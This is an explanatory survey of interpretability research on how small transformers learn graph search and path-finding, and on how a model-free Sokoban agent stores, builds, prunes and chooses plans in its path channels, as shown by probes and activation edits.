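Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the only relevant information in layer 3's output is the node two edges above the goal, then swapping that output between any two trees that share the node should not affect performance. When the researchers swapped the heads' outputs in this way, the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. They also worked out the mechanism from the weights of the first two layers, but the MLPs made this intractable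 in later layers, so the evidence for layers 3 to 6 is only causal.

On paths of more than five edges, the same swaps still worked for the first four layers but not for the last two. On these longer paths, the network combines several climbs. It runs climbs from other nodes in parallel, using positions whose contents it no longer needs, such as the commas between edges. Most of these positions usually start from one particular node (node 6 for position 36, for example). They come before the goal in the input, so their starting nodes cannot depend on it. If the last position holds the chain B→C→G and one of the spare positions holds A→E→B, the later layers can join the two at B and move up two more levels at once.

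A probe read these extra chains from the spare positions with an F1 score of 0.93. Overwriting those positions after layer 4 with values from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones.

The last two heads also apply a heuristic. Every edge that doesn't start at the current node lowers the logit of its child and raises the logit of its parent. These effects roughly cancel for most nodes that have both a parent and children, while the logits of leaves are only lowered. The current node's children aren't lowered, so those with children of their own end up with higher logits. The network thus favours a next step that isn't an immediate dead end. This is a good guess on long paths because, with only 16 nodes in total, a long path leaves few for side branches.

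The network's 99.7% accuracy therefore comes from both an algorithm and a heuristic. When Brinkmann and colleagues left the heuristic and the parallel chains intact and scrubbed the rest, the network kept most of its performance at all path lengths. They studied a single network, though, and analysed it only on edge lists that run from the leaves to the root. Other orders seemed to produce similar mechanisms with different spare positions.

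### Merging sets in general graphs

In a general graph a vertex can have several parents, so climbing from the goal also involves choices. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer on directed graphs with no cycles and up to 41 vertices. Given a start and a goal, the transformer has to name the next vertex on a path between them. It has six layers with one attention head each, and every position can attend to every other.

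The difficulty depends on how many steps a solver must explore before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If the goal is six steps away but every wrong branch ends after two, this required depth is only two. Saparov and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of graph, with 883 million examples each:

| Training data | Graphs | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve | Random edges; the required depth is mostly 1 or 2 | Low at greater depths, even some that occurred in training |
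| Star | Chains of equal length that radiate from the start | Reasonable on balanced graphs, lower on naïve ones |
| Balanced | All depths up to 20, equally often | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |

The balanced graphs also block shortcuts. For example, Saparov and colleagues added a chain of vertices leading into the start vertex, because a network could exploit a start that was always the only vertex without incoming edges.

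They propose that the networks trained on balanced graphs use an algorithm called path-merging. Each vertex's position stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it. In every layer, each vertex copies the set of a vertex at the edge of its own set and merges the two, so the set can roughly double. On a chain 1→2→3→...→9, vertex 1 first stores its neighbour, 2. In layer 2 it copies from vertex 2 and reaches 3, in layer 3 it copies from 3 and reaches 5, and in layer 4 it copies from 5 and reaches 9. All other vertices do the same at the same time. Six layers could in principle cover 32 steps, compared with five for a single climb in the tree network. (Whether computing reachable sets in this way counts as search is partly a matter of definition.)

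To test this, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the network's computation for each of 2,000 inputs. They changed one attention weight at a time and kept those whose change noticeably lowered the logit of the network's answer or disturbed an important weight in the last layer. Then they altered the input tokens and positions to find what information each of the kept weights depended on. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every vertex on the path from start to goal into the final position.

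Path-merging explained the trained networks' behavior on almost all inputs, and the same analysis did not find it in an untrained network. However, the analysis discarded any attention link that didn't fit the hypothesis, so it cannot rule out that the networks also use other algorithms or heuristics, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge.

The networks also carry out the algorithm imperfectly, often merging smaller sets than the largest ones available. Training doesn't push them to merge larger ones, because six layers are more than these graphs require. This would explain why a network trained on depths up to 12 could handle depths 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

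Path-merging can run in either direction, since a vertex can store either the vertices it can reach or the vertices that can reach it. The network trained on depths up to 20 worked backwards from the goal. In the one trained on depths up to 12, layers 1 and 4 seemed to work backwards and layers 2 and 3 forwards. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on the random starting weights. This remains a guess, because there was only one network of each kind and the two had different training data.

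Larger graphs caused a more serious problem. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starts for each graph size. As the maximum size grew, the share of runs that learned even the training data fell to nearly zero. On graphs of 31 vertices, bigger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but a network's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to find the right one.

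Letting the network write out its search one step at a time did not help enough either. A three-layer network could learn to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try the next, at every graph size tested. But learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed fewer training examples but not less computation. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, although they leave open that much larger models or a different training method might. All their networks were small and trained only on graph search, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

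### How the training data selects an algorithm or a shortcut

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer a theory of why the choice of training graphs matters so much. In their task, a transformer must decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in an undirected graph.

Let A be the matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge connects nodes i and j, or if i = j, and a 0 otherwise. The entry of Aᵏ for i and j counts the walks of k steps between them, where a step may also stay in place. It is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k steps apart. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, an attention layer can multiply three copies of the matrix built so far, which triples the distance covered. L layers can therefore handle distances up to 3ᴸ, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for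 three. They prove that this limit is exact when the weights are not negative, since every such network fails on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1.

Under their assumptions, the weights of each layer split into two parts. One computes powers of A, and the other is a heuristic that predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many edges, whether or not a path joins them. Connected nodes more than 3ᴸ steps apart strengthen the heuristic during training, because only the heuristic can get them right. Unconnected nodes with many edges weaken it, because it wrongly connects them. Ye and colleagues prove that the heuristic disappears when the penalty from unconnected graphs outweighs the reward from connected ones, and that it grows when too many training graphs contain connected nodes more than 3ᴸ steps apart.

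The proof requires non-negative weights that treat all nodes alike, but the prediction also held for ordinary transformers. A two-layer network trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, it almost never got every pair of nodes right, although no distance in these graphs exceeds 9. After Ye and colleagues removed all training graphs with distances above 9, the network generalised to the chains. Removing too many graphs also hurt performance. When no training graph had a distance above two, one-layer networks, which can reach three steps, failed on chains that needed all three.

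This probably doesn't explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks failed on larger graphs. Eight layers of path-merging can in principle cover 128 steps, so the networks' reach was very unlikely to be the limit.

Graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of the input graph, can also learn shortcuts. *MINAR* (2026) introduces a method for finding circuits in these networks. In a network trained on shortest paths, the method recovered the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates each node's shortest known distance using those of its neighbours. In another network, trained to run Bellman–Ford and a second algorithm in parallel, it found a learned shortcut.

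### What theorists have proved about learning to search

Three recent papers prove that training can find weights that solve a path-finding task, not just that such weights exist. The proofs cover networks that write out their steps or move through the graph instead of working out the path internally.

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a single-layer transformer on the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues. The network first writes the path from goal to root, one node at a time, and then writes it again in reverse. One attention head finds the next node, and a second tracks which half of the task is under way and switches to the second half when the path reaches the root. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent brings the training error as close to zero as desired, and that the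 trained network also solves trees of other shapes and sizes, as long as their node labels come from the same set.

Their assumptions remove much of the difficulty. All training trees are perfect binary trees of the same depth, the training examples include every intermediate step, and only some of the weight matrices are trained. Each edge is given as a single unit containing both parent and child, so the network does not have to learn to bring them together, a step that takes up layer 1 of Brinkmann and colleagues' network.

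*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such proofs to an agent that moves through a tree and learns from reward. The agent first trains on trees with one level below the root, but this doesn't teach it to reliably move back up after it has tried all the children of a deeper node. It learns to do this in a second stage, which uses trees with two levels and keeps most weights frozen. The complete depth-first search then works on deeper trees.

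*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves that two layers are enough for depth-first search on directed graphs, which can contain loops and dead ends. In the second layer, one head raises the scores of the current node's children and lowers the scores of nodes already visited. The other head gives a smaller boost to the node the search came from, so the network backs up only when no unvisited child remains. A single layer could do this only with capacity that grows with the square of the number of nodes, rather than roughly in proportion to that number.

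With more layers, the network can look further ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every k ≥ 3, there is a transformer with k layers that checks whether the goal is within

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps through each unvisited child, and moves to a child that passes. That radius is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. The first two layers collect the edges and neighbours, the last one picks the move, and each layer in between doubles the distance covered, much as in path-merging. The check only gives a yes or no for each child, so the network need not find the shortest path, and the theorem doesn't promise that the whole search becomes exponentially faster.

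This result shows that such weights exist. The learning theorem in the same paper covers only two layers, without the extra look-ahead. It also assumes that the first layer is fixed in advance, the second starts from specially chosen weights, and training uses a single graph under all possible relabellings of its vertices. Under these conditions, training leads to correct depth-first search on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. Ma and Sojoudi wrote all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the error fell at the predicted rates.

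None of these theorems shows that a deep network will learn path-merging. The work by Ye and colleagues comes closest because it covers training several layers together, but only for a simplified network and for determining connectivity rather than choosing a next step.

### Internal maps of mazes and streets

A maze is also a graph, with squares as nodes and openings between them as edges. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained on mazes build an internal map of the openings and use it. They analysed two transformers, Stan and Terry, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%. The two differ mainly in how they encode token positions. Stan learned a separate code for each position, while Terry used rotary encoding.

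The input describes each opening by the coordinates of its two squares, followed by a semicolon. In both networks, heads in the first layer copy the two coordinates to the semicolon, the same kind of gathering that Brinkmann and colleagues found in trees. Spies and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each opening had its own feature in both Terry and Stan, but Stan also had a general feature that all openings shared. This shared feature may explain why earlier attempts to edit such maps with linear probes failed, since a single probe direction would have disturbed it as well.

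Spies and colleagues edited the network's map by switching on the feature for an opening that wasn't in the maze, or switching off the feature for one that was. They then checked whether the network solved the altered maze, using 200 examples for each opening. Edits could redirect the path through an opening that existed only in the network's activations, so the network uses the map. Adding openings worked better than removing them.

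However, only Terry allows a fair comparison of additions and removals. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the removals could not have worked. Testing a removal meant starting from a maze with an extra opening, which made the input longer than those in Stan's training, and Stan already failed on such inputs. This makes the successful additions more interesting, because Stan could sometimes use an extra opening in its internal map even though it failed when the same opening was in the input.

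These edits show that the networks use a map, but not how they find a route through it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied both questions in *World Modeling in Transformers*, using a much larger, 48-layer network trained on random routes through Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues, who trained the network, concluded in 2024 that it was far from having learned the street map, because a map reconstructed from its outputs contained many impossible streets.

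Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the same network. When they activated the feature for one intersection and gave the network a move, the feature for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also shifted the network's internal position to an intersection next to the destination. They used a lenient standard, counting an intersection as a success if the next move reached the destination from the new position in at least one case, and 99.3% of the intersections they could test met it.

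The network has a separate signal for the direction of the destination, which favours legal moves that lead that way. Without this signal, its moves remained legal but it rarely reached distant destinations. The network does not appear to trace a complete route on this map.

Most of its errors come from losing track of its position. The features for 4,516 intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so they overlap. On long routes, the signal for the current intersection can weaken until another intersection's feature interferes and produces a turn that doesn't exist. In a test with destinations much farther away than in training, 8.5% of routes contained such a turn. In about a quarter of these errors, the correct intersection's feature was still the most active, and removing the interference cut the probability of a nonexistent turn by about 90%.

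## Sokoban: evidence that an agent forms plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull boxes or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box in the entrance to a corridor can close off everything behind it. Because one wrong move can make a level impossible to finish, it helps to work out the consequences of a push beforehand. In general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

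### An agent without a built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, gains 10 for finishing the level and gets a small penalty for every step. This is model-free reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from reward alone. It has no simulator of the game in which to try out moves, unlike programs such as AlphaZero, and its network is not laid out to imitate a planning algorithm, unlike those of some other agents. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a web page about later work on the same kind of agent, counts both such a simulator and such a network as explicit world models.

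Its design is called DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. Most later work examines DRC(3,3), a convolutional recurrent network whose three layers run three times before each move. Each run through the layers is called a tick. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. These numbers, called the cell state, carry over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished calculation. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so distant squares can influence each other quickly.

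### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues looked for three things they would expect of a planner: success on unfamiliar levels, learning from few examples and better play with more time to compute. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels. A large ResNet, a network without memory, solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in simulator solved 84%. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a version with one layer and one tick did 33.5 points worse. DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, more than it had trained on.

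Guez and colleagues gave the network more time by making the agent stand still at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board. With up to ten of these thinking steps, the agent solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, which are levels that a weaker agent had failed ten times. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 4.7% when the network receives the first observation ten times. Taufeeque and colleagues had measured the same gain with six thinking steps in an earlier replication, and slightly less with 16.

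The gain is net of some new failures. With six thinking steps, the replicated agent solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where greedy play works badly. On the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on average.

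All of this behaviour could in principle come from good heuristics that the network applies repeatedly. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour and did not examine how the network computes its moves.

### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a loop back to its starting square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels and proposed that they give the network time to compute. Most cycles began in the first five steps, when a mistake can do the most damage. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles.

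In a more direct test, they made the agent stand still just before a cycle for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, at least the next 30 steps were the same as those it had taken after walking the cycle. The network's internal plan, as read by a probe, also improved by 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 during other steps at the same stage of a level.

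In this version of the game, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, and training discounts later rewards by 3% per step, so pacing through a four-step cycle loses 0.4 points and reduces the value of everything after it by about 11%. Pacing survived two billion training steps despite these losses, which suggests that the extra computation makes up for them. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the ResNet almost never paces, so training can remove cycles when they do enough harm. But cycles are much more harmful to the ResNet. It has no memory, so on returning to the same position it would choose the same moves again and never escape. The evidence that training rewards pacing is therefore indirect, although there is good evidence that pacing and standing still have much the same effect.

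### Plans stored square by square

To find out whether the network represents a plan, a researcher has to guess what form the plan takes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that the network attaches it to the squares of the board. They defined two labels for every square:

- Agent approach direction: the direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square, or "never".
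- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

If the agent is going to push a box right twice and then up, the box's current square is labelled "right", the next square is also labelled "right", and the one after that is labelled "up". The correct labels can't be known until the level is over, so a probe that reads them at the start is predicting the agent's later behaviour.

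Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent, which solved 97.3% of new levels, and fitted linear probes to its cell state. Each probe saw only the 32 numbers for one square. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. Since most squares have the label "never", they used the macro F1 score, which gives all five labels equal weight and is 1 for a perfect probe. Averaging their results for the separate labels gives these scores:

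| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 × 3 squares, layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The raw board is an easy baseline to beat, because a single square contains almost no information about routes. Including the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score but adds little to the score of the probes on the network, so the network's activations at a square already contain most of the information about that square's future. The network probes' scores also rose early in training, over the same period that the agent began to benefit from thinking steps.

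Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on their own agent. On medium levels, the F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions, and the probes could predict actions about 50 steps ahead. A probe on the ResNet, which has no memory and must work out its plan again at every step, also predicted box moves 50 steps ahead, with 80% accuracy.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of actions in order, such as left, left, up. Probes trained to predict the action one to ten steps ahead did only moderately better than the baseline, even though they took a whole layer as input. Bush and colleagues consider the hypothesis falsified. Weak results from linear probes can't falsify it, but they do make the map of squares the better description.

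### How the plans form and improve

Running the probes at every tick shows how a plan develops. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 levels and found that the plan matched the agent's later behaviour more closely over the 15 ticks. In individual levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, until they met.

Some routes also changed. In one level, the initial plan sent a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box and target. Within a few ticks, the plan switched to a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, the plan initially sent two boxes to the same target, then changed the destination of one of them. The network found a way around a wall that Bush and colleagues added across a planned route, but it sometimes kept the old route when they removed a wall to open a shortcut.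 Plans connecting boxes to targets formed even when they removed the agent from the board.

These are selected examples from levels that Bush and colleagues designed by hand, but for one set of levels they counted how many the agent solved. Each level in this set had a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a quick point but makes the level unsolvable. If the agent builds its plan backwards from the far end, it should need more time to detect this problem when the corridor is longer. As predicted, the agent needed more thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels as the corridor got longer: none for length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

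### Steering the agent

A readable plan might still have no influence on what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by editing the activations h along a probe's direction p, by just enough to raise the probe's score h·p to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Taufeeque and colleagues then checked whether the agent made the move in the edited plan. Edits to box directions succeeded 43.7% of the time on average. Many of the failed edits were for moves that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall from which it could not reach a target. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 77.8%. For agent directions, the rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

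Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's entire route. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. Until the agent set off, they also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent took the long route and solved the level. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

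| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors diverted the agent in roughly 30% of cases at most layers, and some sets of them did much better than others, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the short route at all. The probe vectors were far more reliable, and the plan decoded with the probes afterwards usually followed the new route as well. Success fell when Bush and colleagues left the short route alone and edited only the start of the long one. It fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route, so the network may plan the two differently.

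The edits can also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, it solved none without thinking steps but the vast majority with them. Adding the right direction at the corridor's entrance, or to the box beside it, let the agent solve levels without thinking steps. This is better evidence than a detour, since random damage to a network rarely makes it solve a puzzle it would otherwise fail.

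The two studies tested different situations, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much the agent's planned path matters. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single moves during ordinary play, when the agent is often pushing a box, whereas Bush and colleagues isolated a choice between two walking routes. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the agent's representation of its own movement affects its actions only when the agent is not pushing a box.

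### What the probes leave out

The probes and interventions together show that the network represents a plan and acts on it. The plan recovered by the probes is incomplete, because a map of directions doesn't give the order in which to move the boxes. The agent occasionally fails on problems where this order matters. In one level, it pushed a box onto a target, removed it to make room for a second box, and then kept swapping the two indefinitely.

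Whether the network searches is harder to settle. Bush and colleagues interpret the abandoned routes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but a route can also disappear because a local rule erases arrows that lead into an obstacle. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for several complete plans held at once and for values that could decide between them, but found neither. A probe can show that a route disappeared between one tick and the next, but identifying the computation that removed it requires reading the weights. This became easier once Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that individual channels store the planned directions.

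## Sokoban: how the network builds and chooses a plan

The probes that read the Sokoban agent's plan combine all 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues show that just one of these numbers often carries the information. This let them work out, from the weights connecting the numbers, how the network builds a route and why it sometimes drops one.

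They examined the DRC(3,3) agent they had trained for their earlier study. It has 1.28 million parameters, about 1% as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues.

### Reading a path channel

A channel is a map of the board made by taking the same one of the 32 numbers from every square. The three layers have 96 channels in total. A path channel shows future moves. For example, a high activation on a square in a box-right channel means that the agent will push a box right when one is on that square.

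Suppose a box has to go two squares down and two squares right. The path channels then hold this route:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | down (box starts here) | | |
| Row 2 | down | | |
| Row 3 | right | right | target |

A box-down channel is active on the two squares marked "down", and a box-right channel is active on the two marked "right". A researcher can read the plan by starting at the box and following the active direction on each square. The real channels need correcting first, because many of their maps are shifted a square or two relative to the board, and in some channels negative values mark the planned moves.

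Standard tools such as automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders did not work well on this network, so Taufeeque and colleagues went through all 96 channels by hand. They sorted them as follows:

| Group | Channels | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where the agent will push a box in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will step in one direction |
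| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels.

To check the labels, they tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board, with and without the agent's later moves. Including the later moves raised the correlation between prediction and activation from 0.21 to 0.66 for the box channels, but only from 0.71 to 0.77 for the entity channels, as expected for channels that mark targets. For the unlabelled channels, it rose from 0.16 to 0.40. Some of them therefore probably carry part of the plan too, and the path channels are less distinct from the rest than the counts suggest.

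Each direction has several channels, partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This split lets the network store two pushes for one square, such as a push to the right soon and a push down later, when a second box comes through. The split also records some of the move order that a single map of directions leaves out.

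### How a layer updates a channel

At every tick, each layer computes new values for each channel and square:

c = f · c_old + i · j

h = o · tanh(c)

Here c is the cell state, which Bush and colleagues probed, and h is the hidden state, which feeds into the other layers and the next tick. Tanh squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. The four gates f, i, j and o are weighted sums of nearby values, squeezed to between 0 and 1 for f and j and between −1 and 1 for i and o. A value of j near zero can therefore keep a channel inactive, and i and o can make its activation negative.

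The weighted sums combine the output of the encoder (the part of the network that first processes the picture of the board), the previous layer's hidden state, and the layer's own hidden state from the last tick. The weights form kernels, 3 × 3 grids that cover a square and its eight neighbours.

The path channels are part of the hidden state, which carries most of the plan from one move to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored cell state with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent solved no levels.

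### Starting and lengthening a route

The encoder has two layers with no nonlinear step between them, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights by those of a gate to get a single 9 × 9 kernel that maps the picture directly to a path channel. These combined kernels start short segments of a route. In a box-right channel, a box activates squares to its right, and a target activates squares to its left because pushing a box right from those squares brings it closer to the target. One channel's kernel starts segments only at the agent and the boxes.

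Plan extension kernels then lengthen the segments. They connect path channels to each other, and they encode where a push takes a box:

- Forwards and straight: "right" on one square adds "right" to the next square on its right, where the box will be after the push.
- Backwards and straight: "right" on one square adds "right" to the square on its left, from which the box could have come.
- Forwards with a turn: "right" on one square adds "down" to the next square on its right.
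- Backwards with a turn: "down" on one square adds "right" to the square on its left.

The same patterns exist for the other directions. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

This description comes from averages over many kernels. Among the individual kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues display for downward pushes, many match the ideal pattern but most do not. According to the paper's main text, most of the others have the same pattern shifted by a square or spread over one or two more squares. The rules above therefore describe the kernels' combined effect better than the effect of any single kernel.

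Each kernel moves information only one square. Routes can still grow by more than one square per move, because the network applies nine layers in sequence before each move and several layers have channels for the same direction. On a 20 × 20 level, segments reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four steps.

Bush and colleagues' probes had already shown routes growing from both ends, and the kernels explain how. The pattern is easy to miss. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained box-pushing agent and asked whether it plans. The teams rediscovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings on average, but missed that the planning runs in both directions.

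### Stopping at obstacles and pruning dead ends

On their own, the extension kernels would extend a route past the target or into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues measured what each part of the network contributed to one box-right channel. The extension kernels made positive contributions to squares beyond both ends of the finished route. Negative contributions from the encoder and the channels that mark targets cancelled these out.

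Negative values can also remove part of a route that the network has already built. The main example is a 20 × 20 level where the obvious way back from the target is a dead end:

1. The route grows backwards from the target until it reaches a junction, where it can continue upwards or turn left. The weights for going straight are larger, so it continues upwards. (The channel involved is box-down, because the box would travel the other way.)
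2. It reaches a wall, turns left in a box-right channel and runs into a second wall.
3. The o gate is strongly negative on wall squares, so the box-right channel becomes negative at the dead end.
4. The forward extension kernels, which normally lengthen routes from the box, spread this negative value along the segment towards the junction.
5. "Down" weakens at the junction and "right" becomes active there instead. The route now grows to the left, and meets the segment that has grown from the box.

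The network does this with its existing extension kernels. They work in both directions, so a positive or negative value at one end of a segment spreads to the other end.

To test the explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations on the wall squares near the dead end to be positive. The bad segment then stayed in the plan, which went through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when the activation on a planned square fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had turned negative. Forcing the neighbour's activation to be positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

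The long-term result is good evidence that negative values cause the pruning, but the short-term result leaves about half the cases unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that negative values in short-term channels have other uses, including choosing between competing directions, and that they did not filter those cases out.

### Choosing between two routes

A box can often reach its target in more than one way. In the small example above, it could also go right twice and then down twice. With both routes active, the map looks like this:

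| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | down or right (box) | right | down |
| Row 2 | down | | down |
| Row 3 | right | right | target |

The routes conflict only on the box's own square, where one requires a push down and the other a push to the right. Short-term path channels for different directions suppress each other when they are active on the same square. A strongly active "down" channel pushes the j gate of the "right" channel towards zero, and vice versa. The stronger channel is suppressed less, so its lead grows with every tick until the other is inactive. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

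This can happen within two ticks, as in the following example with invented numbers. "Down" starts at 1.00 and "right" at 0.90. At each tick, each value becomes 1.5 times itself minus the other's value, with a minimum of zero. After one tick, they are at 0.60 and 0.35. After two, "down" is at 0.55 and "right" is at zero, so "down" then grows with nothing subtracted from it. Without the subtraction, both would keep growing.

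The real network behaved much like this on a level with two equally good routes, one down and then right, the other right and then down. The down-then-right route started with slightly stronger activations, and over the six ticks of steps 1 and 2 it came to dominate and the other disappeared. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network could not choose between them.

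This experiment shows two candidate plans and some kind of choice between them. Search also requires evaluating outcomes, but the network chooses by comparing the strength of two activations on one square, which may not reflect how the two plans would turn out.

Long-term channels are not suppressed this way, so they can hold a later push through a square while a short-term channel holds an earlier one. When the agent makes the earlier push, the short-term channel becomes inactive on that square and stops suppressing the others. The later push can then move from its long-term channel to the short-term channel for the same direction. The j gate also controls this transfer.

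### From the plan to a move

The network still has to turn a box's route into steps for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand one square above it, and the kernels from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel shift the activations up by one square. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which fill in the agent's path to the box.

Four channels, one for each direction, then pick out the agent's next move at its current square. Four more spread that move across the whole board, and the output stage reads it from there.

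After the agent moves, the network must remove the completed step from its plan. The encoder kernels do this by responding to the new positions of the agent and the box with the opposite sign to the activation that represents the step, which erases it.

### Testing the account

If the path channels store the plan, erasing the values they carry over from earlier steps should hurt the agent much more than erasing those of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on medium-difficulty levels by setting the stored values of chosen channels to zero and letting the network recompute them from the board image and the remaining channels.

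| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row rules out the explanation that the path channels matter more only because there are more of them. However, the test only measures how much the network relies on memory in these channels. The other channels include those for the next action, which the network can rebuild at every step, so they could still be important even though the loss is small. The 10.5% fall also suggests that some lasting information is stored outside the 59 path channels.

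They also edited the channels directly to change the agent's next action. They tried this at 10,000 points in ordinary levels and counted a point as a success if they could produce any alternative action.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
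| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using a probe | 20.7% |

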